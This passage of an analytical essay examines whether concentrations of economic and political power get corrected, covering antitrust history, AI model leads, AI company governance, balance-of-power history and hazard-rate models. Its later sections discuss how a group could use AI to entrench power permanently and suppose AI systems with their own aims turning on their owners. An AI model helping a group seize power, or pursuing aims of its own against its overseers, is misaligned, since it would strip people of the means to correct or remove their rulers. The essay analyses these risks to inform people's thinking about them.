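These findings are compatible. If eight companies each have an eighth of a market, and over ten years four of them each buy one of the others, half of the companies have disappeared, as a half-life of ten years predicts, and each remaining company has a quarter of the market. Larger companies can also replace the leaders. US Steel was the biggest American company at the start of the twentieth century and now belongs to a Japanese rival, while technology companies now hold the top places.

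Kwon and colleagues point out that size is not the same as market power. If a national supermarket chain opens in a town that had only one grocer, national concentration rises, but shoppers in that town have more choice. The tax statistics also group companies by size without identifying them, so they can't show how often the leaders changed. They do suggest that the disappearance of individual companies hasn't spread economic power more widely. Companies are often dislodged, but mostly by other large companies.

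### Does market power wear off?

In Project Syndicate, the economist Mordecai Kurz argues that a leading company can keep its position indefinitely unless the state intervenes. Most companies survive ordinary price competition with lower profits, he writes, but a technology race leaves only one or a few winners. The winner can keep updating its product, protect it with patents and buy small companies that have promising alternatives. Potential rivals then find it safer to cooperate with the winner than to challenge it.

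A simple example shows why buying rivals is attractive. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year. If a newcomer enters the market, prices fall and each company earns 35. The newcomer's business is worth 35 a year to its founder, but keeping it out is worth 65 a year to the monopolist. A buyout at any price in between leaves both sides better off, and customers keep paying monopoly prices.

Kurz estimates that monopoly profits reached 31% of American corporate income in the Gilded Age before the First World War, and have reached about 25% since 1981. He credits the antitrust campaigns of Theodore Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal with ending the first period. On his account, market power declines only when a government decides to reduce it.

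Economists of innovation tend to view the same profits more favorably. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that the hope of a temporary monopoly leads firms to invest in risky inventions, and that the most important competition comes from new products that destroy the market for old ones, a process he called creative destruction. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product than an outsider does, because the new product takes sales from the monopolist's existing one. A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, but the company continued to rely on film and filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

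Kurz's estimates may also be too high. He treats what remains of a company's income after wages and the normal cost of capital as monopoly profit, but some of it could be a reward for taking risks or for earlier research. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales, although they rose slightly after the 1980s. Industries in which concentration grew faster tended to increase their output faster, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that big companies grew mainly by suppressing competition.

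Internet search provides some evidence for each side. In the late 1990s, Google entered a market full of search engines such as AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos, and beat them with a better product (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). It won easily while the market had no rich leader to defend it. By 2009, Google had become such a leader, handling about 80% of American searches, and nobody has displaced it in the more than fifteen years since. Schumpeter may still turn out to be right about search, but his theory doesn't specify how long creative destruction will take.

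### Standard Oil, AT&T and Google

When competition fails, the state can step in. The table compares the main federal cases against three American companies. The dates of dominance are approximate because companies become dominant gradually.

| | Dominant from | Dominance to lawsuit | Lawsuit to remedy | What the remedy changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | about 1880 | 26 years | 5 years (1906–1911) | Split into 34 companies |
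| AT&T | 1920s | about 50 years | 9 years (1974–1984) | Local telephone service split off into seven companies |
| Google, search | about 2009 | 11 years | 5 years (2020–2025) | No exclusive deals, and some data sharing with rivals |
| Google, advertising technology | about 2011 | 12 years | almost 4 years (2023–2026) | Must work with rival systems on equal terms |

In each case, the remedy came at least fifteen years after the company became dominant, and most of that time passed before anyone sued. These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, and many dominant companies never face a lawsuit.

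Earlier attempts had failed or achieved less. Ohio's highest court ruled against the Standard Oil trust in 1892, but the owners reorganised the business under New Jersey's more permissive laws. AT&T settled a case in 1956 by agreeing to license its patents, including those on the transistor, and to stay out of other industries. The settlement helped other companies build the electronics industry but left AT&T's telephone monopoly intact.

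Competition had already weakened Standard Oil by the time the Supreme Court broke it up. The company's share of American oil refining had fallen from about 90% to about 65%, as new fields in Texas gave rivals such as Gulf and Texaco their own supply. The breakup gave each shareholder shares in all the new companies, so John D. Rockefeller remained a leading owner of businesses that were now supposed to compete with each other, and his fortune grew as their share prices rose.

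AT&T's breakup did more for customers, who could soon choose between several long-distance companies. But pieces of both companies later recombined. One of AT&T's seven local companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and by the end of 2006 it had combined four of the original seven. Exxon and Mobil, the two largest descendants of Standard Oil, merged in 1999. Neither AT&T nor Standard Oil regained its old monopoly, so the breakups dislodged entrenched power, even though much of their industries became concentrated again.

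### Why the courts left Google whole

Google lost both its antitrust cases but kept all its businesses. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement as long as the deals weren't exclusive.

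The second case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. Publishers use one Google product to offer their space and another, an exchange, to auction it. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two products. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell both. She refused on 2 September 2026, as Montoya (2026) describes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Google must instead let rival exchanges compete on equal terms for six years, supervised by a court-appointed monitor. The government had wanted fifteen years.

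Brinkema thought that a sale would be very complicated, that rules on conduct could achieve the same result, and that the government should have found a buyer first. Montoya replies that whenever Google dropped one way of favouring itself, it invented another. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that European regulators examined the same conduct and concluded that only selling part of the business would fix it. It's too early to know who is right, because the monitor's work has hardly begun.

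Both judges also gave some weight to the possibility that AI would disrupt Google's markets, so they were partly relying on the market to correct itself. A judge who expects competition to weaken a monopoly has a good reason to intervene less, but if that expectation is wrong, neither competition nor the court removes the monopoly. Google is now one of the leading AI developers, and Montoya thinks AI has so far strengthened its position in search.

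Neither case is over. Google and the Justice Department have both appealed in the search case and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A group of states wants the appeals court to ban all payments for default placement. They argue that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according to a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. In the advertising case, Google has appealed, and newspaper publishers are pursuing their own claims for damages.

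American enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* notes, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. One of these attempts was a case against Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 a judge decided that Meta no longer had a monopoly, largely because of competition from TikTok. Competition had apparently reduced Meta's market power, as the government was trying to do, although Meta still owns both apps.

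Antitrust law also has a narrow aim. American courts treat a monopoly as illegal only if its owner gained or kept it by improper means. A company that came to dominate the economy simply because its AI was much better than everyone else's might not have broken any antitrust law.

### How far ahead are the leading AI developers?

On present evidence, no AI company has anything like Standard Oil's dominance. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and Anthropic was founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI. Anthropic's models now compete with those of Google, whose researchers invented the design that both newcomers build on. This fits Schumpeter's view that new firms challenge dominant ones through innovation, though the older firms have protected themselves by investing in the newcomers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each put billions of dollars into Anthropic.

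Rivals also catch up quickly. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since the best publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight models released since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out, so the gap hasn't clearly widened or narrowed.

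A lag of a few months limits what the leading company can charge. In September 2026, the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on a similar index and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but other researchers have found similar lags. Investors have begun to worry that the leading laboratories' main product will become a cheap commodity (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). If that happens, a company will struggle to become dominant by selling access to its models.

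The same lag could mean much more if progress sped up. Mozilla uses data from the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a task a model can usually complete, by the time the task would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every D months, a leader who is L months ahead can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla estimates a 4.4-month lag and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which means the leader can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its followers can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, the leader's tasks would be 21 times as long. The followers might also speed up, which would shrink the lag and could keep the advantage at 1.7 times, but that depends on whether they have access to whatever is speeding up the leader.

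Open-weight competition also depends on developers continuing to give their models away. A company that took the lead would have less reason to publish its weights, and a government could ban publication. The United States debated such a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

### What model rankings leave out

Public scores cover only released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a laboratory used a model internally for four months before releasing it, a rival that seemed three months behind would be seven months behind. This hidden lead has little effect on prices, since customers can't buy a private model, but it matters a great deal if the laboratory is using the model to help build its successor, or if someone wants to use it to gain political power.

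Computing power is much harder to copy than a model. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and Nvidia designs a large share of the ones used for AI. A newcomer can download a model like Kimi in an afternoon but would need several years to build a chip factory. If two companies have equally good models but one has a hundred times as many chips, it can run a hundred times as many copies, which is like having a hundred times as many equally skilled employees. In an economy where AI did most of the work, companies with equally good models could therefore have very unequal power.

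Chip suppliers could also protect against concentration. Nvidia, for instance, has a commercial interest in keeping many AI developers in business, because it would lose bargaining power if only one customer remained. But a shortage of chips lets suppliers and governments choose who gets to compete, and a leading AI company with enough money can buy years of production in advance.

Advanced AI could weaken the other sources of new competition too. Anthropic exists because experienced researchers could leave OpenAI, take their skills with them and raise money. If AI systems did the research, people who left would take much less with them, because the laboratory would keep the systems. Arrow's argument would also be weaker, because a laboratory with millions of AI researchers could pursue every idea that might replace its product. A newcomer would need an idea that the leader had missed and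 enough computing power to develop it before the leader noticed.

Courts would have even more trouble keeping up with AI. ChatGPT was two months old when the Justice Department filed its case about advertising technology. The remedy came 43 months later. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 5.5 months, it would have grown more than 200-fold in that time. A court can order a company to share data or sell a business, but an order based on evidence from several years earlier may no longer fit the market. Regulators could move faster if they had the power to act before a trial, though they would also make more mistakes.

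Power can also become concentrated while firms still compete. Three AI companies might compete fiercely over prices and still employ most of the world's useful labour between them. Customers would benefit from the rivalry, but a few dozen people could make the most important decisions.

### Who controls an AI company?

Outsiders can sometimes change a company without breaking it up, by replacing the people who run it. In most public companies, shareholders can vote out the directors. Anthropic's shareholders have almost no such power, as Fortune reported in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares to the public. A trust whose members may not directly own Anthropic stock chooses most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

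This arrangement has a reasonable purpose, which is to let directors refuse if investors push the company to release a dangerous but profitable model. But directors who don't answer to investors can just as easily refuse those who want the company to be more careful. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of the seven remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's powers have no such condition, although they can be amended. The company therefore lacks a mechanism that has often corrected bad management, and the public has to rely on the judgement of the trustees and founders.

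*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, just before the shares went on sale, when public criticism was the main tool left to the people behind it. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power while racing to build such AI first, and urges people to "reject its reckless attempt to amass power". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed. Other signatories, who agree on very little else about AI, include Nobel laureates, the head of a research institute that warns of human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development.

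The sale went ahead the next day and raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount ever (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares rose 17% on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The statement evidently didn't frighten investors, but this is only weak evidence about public pressure in general. A statement can take months to influence legislators, customers or staff, and investors may have seen a warning that a company will become too powerful as a reason to buy its shares.

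Sharp's account of protest suggests a better test, which is whether the people a company depends on stop cooperating with it. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. Although the directors had the legal right to remove him, the staff could have made the company worthless by leaving. They could equally have used that threat to remove a leader. A walkout would be far less of a threat to a laboratory where AI did most of the research.

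## Rival states as a check on a dominant one

A government with nothing to fear from its own people may still have to fear other governments. Foreign armies drove out Napoleon in 1814, Hitler's government in 1945 and Uganda's dictator Idi Amin in 1979. If one country used AI to pull far ahead of the rest, the others would have good reason to try to stop it. States have been in that position many times, with mixed results.

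### What rivals have to do

No world government protects states from each other, so according to balance-of-power theory, when one state becomes strong enough to threaten the independence of the rest, they build up their own forces or ally against it. Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist behind the best-known modern version of the theory, thought this had happened "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) quotes that line and explains why it might be wrong.

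The threatened states have to recognise the danger while they can still act. But several states may be trying to dominate at once, and a coalition that defeats one can clear the way for another. A government may also side with a strong power far away against a weaker enemy next door.

Rivals also have to act together. Suppose the leading state has 100 units of military strength and four rivals have 40 each. Any three of the rivals could stop it, so each is tempted to stay out and let the others fight. If two stay out, the other two have only 80 units and lose. If the leading state can use the losers' resources, it then has up to 180 units against the remaining rivals' 80. It can also bribe some rivals to stay out with a share of the gains.

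Finally, rival states can copy whatever made the leader strong. Such reforms usually take privileges away from some people at home, who tend to resist. The leader may also have found a better way to govern, which lets it hold more territory than any earlier state could. Kaufman and his co-editors note that an international system can change very quickly when effective new methods of administration appear.

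### How often one power came to dominate

Scholars had based balance of power theory almost entirely on modern Europe. Nine researchers therefore tested it elsewhere in an article, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, and a companion book. Their eight case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities' struggle with Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

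The researchers classed a system as balanced if two or more leading states divided power between them, and as dominated if one state had political and military control over most of it. Rome counts as dominant even though it never conquered the Parthians or most of the Germanic tribes. In the case studies, systems repeatedly came to be dominated by one state.

Cases like Assyria and Rome are famous partly because one state won, so they could exaggerate how often balancing fails. The book also uses a larger dataset that codes each system decade by decade. The dataset covers more than 40 systems and 7,500 years (Oxford University Press, 2019), presumably by adding up the years of each system, even when systems overlapped in time. Balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common, and Europe was unusual because no single power dominated it.

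A count of decades doesn't measure how long each period of dominance lasted. A system that alternated between balance and dominance every 50 years and one that spent a thousand years under a single empire could both have had a dominant power in half of their decades. But the result is hard to reconcile with Waltz's view that balance is the normal condition. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, Daniel Nexon's summary of his review of four books on the subject, concludes that only a weak version of the theory is defensible. In that version, states still feel pressure to resist a leading power, but they may not succeed.

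### Why Qin won and Napoleon lost

By the fourth century BCE, seven large states were fighting for control of China. Balancing worked well at first. When Wei became too strong, its neighbour Qi defeated it twice. Qi then became too strong itself, and five states joined forces and crushed it in 284 BCE. Qin, in the far west, was one of the five, and so helped remove its most powerful rival.

Qin had begun reforms in the 350s. It registered households for tax and military service, promoted soldiers for killing enemies, and sent appointed officials to govern land that hereditary lords had controlled. Other states had tried similar reforms, but none carried them as far. Several coalitions attacked Qin and sometimes drove it back, but they broke up after each campaign.

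Qin worked to keep its rivals apart. In 247 BCE a prince of Wei led five states to victory over Qin's army. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, Qin then paid people to spread the rumour that the prince wanted the throne of his brother, the king of Wei, and the king took away his command. Victoria Hui, who wrote the book's chapter on China, emphasises these tactics of bribery and division, which work inside a state as well as between states. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin conquered the other six states one after another. Qi, which had stayed out of the fighting for decades, fell last, almost without resistance.

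Napoleon's enemies made many of the same mistakes, and three coalitions against him failed between 1805 and 1809. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while he beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz, then he crushed Prussia the next year. Russia made peace with him in 1807, and Austria fought him on the continent in 1809 without Russian or Prussian help.

But Napoleon could not reach Britain, which kept paying other countries to fight him, and he lost most of an enormous army in Russia in 1812. Since its defeat, Prussia had copied some of France's methods, opening the officer corps to commoners and training a large reserve. By the autumn of 1813, Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden were fighting him together. In March 1814, Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make peace separately. Napoleon abdicated a month later, and when he returned in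 1815, the alliance re-formed and defeated him.

The coalition succeeded partly because distance and the sea gave its members time to fail and try again. Its victory did little to spread power within countries. The allies restored the French monarchy and divided much of Poland, Germany and Italy among themselves.

### Do old states become fragile?

Statistics on how long states last could show whether outside pressure eventually brings them all down. Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted about 220 years on average, and an empire's chance of ending in any given year did not seem to depend on its age. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same pattern in 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average.

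For comparison, *Here today, gone tomorrow?* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) found that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BCE and 1911 also ended at a constant rate. The table gives all these results as half-lives, alongside the half-life for modern autocracies.

| | Half-life | Chance of ending each year |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese emperors' reigns | 10 years | 7% |
| Autocratic regimes, 1946–2010 | 14 years | 5% |
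| Arbesman's 41 empires | about 150 years | 0.45% |
| Ciliberti's 168 empires | about 210 years | 0.34% |

So a subject could expect to see a new emperor but would probably die before the empire ended.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found a different effect of age in *The vulnerability of aging states*. The risk of a state ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. They studied 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. In the same article, the archaeologist Timothy Kohler says that droughts and other disasters often only trigger a collapse that internal weakness has made possible.

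Both findings could be right. The overall rate of collapse can stay constant even if each empire's risk rises with age. As with autocratic regimes, the average risk among the survivors drops as the fragile ones fall, and ageing could raise it by a similar amount. With only 41 empires, Arbesman could easily have missed a modest effect of ageing.

The results also depend on what counts as one state. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires are a single empire that lasted more than a thousand years, but each Chinese dynasty is separate. The lists probably also miss many empires that collapsed quickly, before they were large enough for anyone to record. The biggest limitation here is that nearly all these states had neighbours strong enough to threaten them, so their lifespans don't show how long a state would last without such neighbours.

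When states did fall, other rulers usually took over their land and people. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) measures the effective number of independent political units, a count that gives large ones more weight. It estimates that over 5,000 years this number fell from nearly a million to 24 when weighted by area, and from about a thousand to 15 when weighted by population. By contrast, the break-up of the European empires after 1945 created dozens of new countries, though many of them soon had dictators.

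### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Qin and Napoleon alarmed their rivals by invading them. A country with a lasting lead in AI might not need to invade anyone. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that it could grow until everyone else became economically insignificant.

If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson's argument requires growth to speed up as an economy gets bigger. This could happen if AI and robots did all the work, because a country could use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output. (He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.) In the simplest version,

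Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, Y(t) is its size after t years, and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and k is 0.001, so that the leader initially grows at 6% a year and the rest of the world at 4%.

| Year | Leader | Everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
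| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output a few weeks later, so it can't hold for long in reality. But the table shows why rivals might react too late. For ten years the leader's share rises by less than a percentage point a year, and most of the change comes in the last few years.

**Trade.** To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader needs to start with more than half of world output. Otherwise the other countries could trade with each other, form the larger economy and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies already have more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The leader would also have to do without foreign suppliers or make them accept its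 terms. No country can currently make advanced chips alone, so a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. Davidson thinks a gradual break is more likely, and that a fast-growing country could soon make up the loss.

Rival states can copy discoveries that the dominant state had to pay for. Britain tried to prevent this by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left for America anyway in 1789, having memorized the design of a cotton mill, and by the end of the nineteenth century American industry had overtaken Britain's. Davidson considers copying the strongest objection to his argument. AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories are outside the United States. If an American AI system showed German workers how to build robots, both the factories and the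 robots would be in Germany.

A reply to the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argues that leaks would largely stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets and so nobody could emigrate with them, as Slater did. Even a small country with a long enough head start might then outgrow the rest of the world, unless others attacked or embargoed it. But this secrecy would protect research much better than products, since a foreign buyer could still take a robot apart to see how it works.

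A country with a temporary technological lead could build in space first and claim most of the sun's energy, only about a billionth of which reaches the earth. It could then keep its advantage after others had caught up technologically. It's unclear whether the first country to arrive could take much more than its share, or whether other countries would let it.

A company would find this harder than a state would. In Davidson's example, a firm with a monopoly on the best AI builds up $1 trillion of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the firm's stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. Davidson originally estimated a doubling time of about a year, which would leave the firm with less than $2 trillion after nine months. He later decided that much faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, but the firm's own government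 would still have to not intervene while the firm grew.

### How often leads last in a simulation

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated a race between two economies thousands of times under different assumptions. In about a fifth of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich within 20 years, which means growing around 26 percentage points faster than the follower each year. In the remaining runs, the lead was also unstable, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

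These shares depend heavily on one number, which sets whether a technological lead shrinks or reinforces itself, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew that number evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so the lead reinforced itself in about five-eighths of the runs before anything else in the model took effect. Someone who expected AI to spread like earlier technologies would choose a different range and see rivals catch up much more.

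Sytsma modeled a follower that starts restricting the leader's access to chips and other supplies once the leader is five times as rich. Even the strongest restrictions kept the leader from becoming a hundred times as rich in only 12% of the runs in which AI improved itself, compared with 93% of the runs in which it didn't. Starting earlier helped in both kinds of run. But the model leaves out alliances, which are central to balance-of-power theory.

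### The United States and China

The current gap looks far too small for either country to outgrow the other. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If two economies followed the same path three months apart and output doubled every year, the leader's economy would be about 19% larger. The same lead would make it eight times as large only if output doubled every month.

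Models are also only part of an economy. American companies have better access to advanced chips, and Washington restricts their sale to China. China has more factories and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and both would matter a great deal if growth came to depend on building robots. The contest is much more even than the one Davidson's argument depends on, though the lead could widen if one side automated AI research first and kept the results to itself.

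Each country can see that the other is a rival, so recognising the threat should be easier than it was for the Chinese states that watched Qin rise. Timing is more of a worry, because Napoleon's enemies needed nine years and several defeats to organise the alliance that beat him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century's events happen ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People would still have to negotiate an alliance, and the country it was meant to restrain might use AI to act faster than they could.

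Other countries might also choose not to join a coalition against the leader. They could get cheap AI services and new medicines by siding with it, and they would feel less threatened by a trading partner than by an invading army. But nuclear weapons let a country with a small economy protect itself against a very large one, as North Korea does. Davidson deliberately leaves out military reactions. Unless the leader found a way to defend itself against nuclear weapons, it could outgrow its rivals and still be unable to give them orders.

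### A world without rivals

If one power controlled the whole world, no foreign army could remove its rulers. Nobody has measured what share of state collapses outsiders cause. As a rough calculation, if they caused half of the collapses among states with the lifespans Ciliberti measured, removing that danger would halve the yearly risk of collapse, from 0.34% to 0.17%, and double the half-life to about 400 years. The state would still fall eventually, but only from internal causes or natural disasters.

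Foreign states have also weakened regimes without invading them. France paid for much of the American Revolution. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans left through it while protests grew at home. People under a single world government would have nowhere to escape to, no ally to ask for weapons, and no better-run country to compare theirs with. Their rulers could neglect the economy without worrying about losing a war to another state.

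But the Qin dynasty collapsed about 15 years after it conquered its last rival state. The rebellion against Qin began with a group of conscripts who were late for duty and expected to be executed for it. Within a few years, one of the rebel leaders had founded the Han dynasty, which took over most of Qin's empire and much of its system of government. A world power with AI soldiers would not need conscripts like those who started the rebellion.

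New rivals could also come from a split, an objection Davidson considers to his own argument. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25, so the members of a winning alliance have reason to distrust each other. He thinks a single country would be less likely to split, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. Roman emperors often failed to prevent such breakaways, because the generals they sent to guard distant frontiers had armies of their own. An emperor whose provinces and armies ran on AI systems loyal to him would have much less to fear from his generals.

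## Does the historical record carry over to advanced AI?

The Qin dynasty, Napoleon and the Soviet Communist Party all eventually lost power, as did almost every other past ruler and ruling family. If every earlier concentration of power ended, it seems reasonable to expect that one built on AI would too.

### The argument from history

The best version of the argument that the historical record carries over to advanced AI rests on the many different ways rulers have fallen. Some rulers who had nothing to fear from voters fell to their own colleagues, and others who had purged their colleagues fell to crowds or foreign armies. East Germany had one of the most thorough secret police forces in history, and its government still collapsed within weeks. Treisman found that rulers' own mistakes contributed to most moves towards democracy, so it was often impossible to say in advance how a particular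 ruler would fall. On this view, the fact that nobody can say today how an AI-enabled group would lose power is only weak evidence that the group would keep it.

Having several mechanisms also makes the total risk to a ruler hard to eliminate. If they work separately, their hazard rates (the yearly chances of losing power) add up. Suppose that insiders contribute 3% a year, protest 2%, elections 1% and foreign states 1%:

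h = 3% + 2% + 1% + 1% = 7%

Half of such rulers would be gone in about ten years. If AI eliminated the first three dangers, the remaining 1% annual risk would still remove half of them within 69 years. To make its power permanent, a group would have to block every mechanism that could remove it, including any that nobody has thought of.

But the mechanisms are less separate than this sum suggests, because they all rely on rulers needing other people. A coup needs officers with troops, a strike needs workers, and an election changes little unless officials carry out the result. If AI let rulers do without other people, it would weaken several of these mechanisms at once.

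### A record without the case people fear

Every ruler in the historical record needed human soldiers, officials and workers, so the record offers no direct evidence of what would happen to a ruler who didn't. The closest cases are rulers who could do without some of their own people, such as Bahrain's monarchy, which survived mass protests with the help of Saudi troops. That is only one case, but it doesn't support the view that societies would correct power concentrated by AI.

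Hadshar accepts that the outcome she fears would be far more extreme than anything in the past. In her December 2025 interview with Qureshi, she said she would expect companies' influence to stay within the historical range if AI never advanced beyond its level at that time. Her prediction depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work.

One reason she gives is that turning money into work has always been difficult. A billionaire whose plan needs a hundred thousand workers has to find that many willing people with the right skills, and very large organisations are hard to run. Raising new workers takes decades. The owner of a good AI worker could copy it as fast as computing power allowed, and the copies would do jobs that people might refuse. Wealth would then turn into power much more quickly than it ever has.

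In the argument from history, every fall also counts as a correction, even when one small group replaced another. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in modern autocracies led to democracy. If a group had a 7% chance of losing power each year, and only a quarter of such losses spread power more widely, the half-life of concentrated power would be about 40 years, not ten. AI could make this worse, because whoever removed the group would probably take over its AI systems and so gain the same means of staying in power.

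People can suffer great harm before a regime falls, even when the fall looks like an unusually quick correction in a dataset of regimes. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years, from 1975 to 1979, before Vietnam's army drove them out. In that time they murdered about a quarter of the population, as 80,000 Hours notes.

Rulers who could never lose power might treat people better, because they would have no practical reason to censor or torture anyone. 80,000 Hours mentions this possibility but does not find it very convincing, since spite and fanaticism would remain. There is little historical support for it either. Long-serving autocrats tend to become more repressive towards the end of their rule, although none was ever completely secure. Even kind rulers could do lasting damage by making their moral mistakes permanent. Few people today would want to live by the values of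 ancient Rome or Victorian England.

### When a falling hazard means permanence

Suppose a group that has just taken control faces a constant hazard of 7% a year, and needs two years to automate its army and administration so thoroughly that nobody can remove it. The chance that it loses power before it finishes is

1 − exp(−0.07 × 2) ≈ 0.13

or 13%. If it needs five years, the chance is 30%.

In reality, the group would probably become safer gradually as it automated. A simple way to model this is to let the hazard start at h₀ and shrink at a continuous rate k:

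h(t) = h₀ × exp(−kt)

To find the chance that the group ever loses power, we add up the hazard over all future years. Because it keeps shrinking, the total is finite, h₀/k, and so

chance of ever being dislodged = 1 − exp(−h₀/k)

The table starts every case at 7% a year.

| Rate of decline, k | Time for the hazard to halve | Dislodged within 5 years | Ever dislodged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 30% | certain |
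| 0.05 | 14 years | 27% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 24% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 17% | 21% |

The results in all four cases look fairly similar over the first five years but are very different in the long run. In the last row, four-fifths of the total chance of removal falls within those first five years. If nobody has removed the group by then, it will probably stay in power for good.

So eventual correction is certain only if the hazard does not fall too fast. It can even fall towards zero, as long as it does so slowly enough. Suppose the hazard starts at 7% but follows

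h(t) = 0.07 / (1 + 0.1t)

This hazard at first falls at the same rate as in the case where k is 0.1. After five years the two hazards are 4.7% and 4.2%, which would be hard to tell apart from a few years of events. But half of the groups would never fall under the faster decline, while all would eventually fall under the slower one, because its hazard adds up to an infinite total over time. Half of them would be gone after 17 years, and about a fifth would last a century.

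Optimists could also reply that natural disasters, quarrels inside the group and unforeseen faults in its machines might keep the group's risk of losing power above some minimum, however good its AI became. The group would then be certain to lose power eventually, but if that minimum were very low, it could take centuries.

All these inputs are illustrative. The 7% is of the same order as the historical rates for autocracies and Chinese emperors, but nobody has measured k for a group that relies on advanced AI, because no such group has existed. The hazard could even rise, for example if the group's AI systems had aims of their own and turned on it. 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of this might deter some people from using AI to seize power. The model does show that even if every regime so far has fallen, this can be weak evidence about a regime whose hazard is falling quickly.

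### Would institutions have time?

Much of the disagreement about AI and concentrated power is about how quickly AI could change a ruler's position. If a group faced a constant 7% annual hazard of being removed, its chance of removal before it could make itself safe would be 75% if that took twenty years and 13% if it took two.

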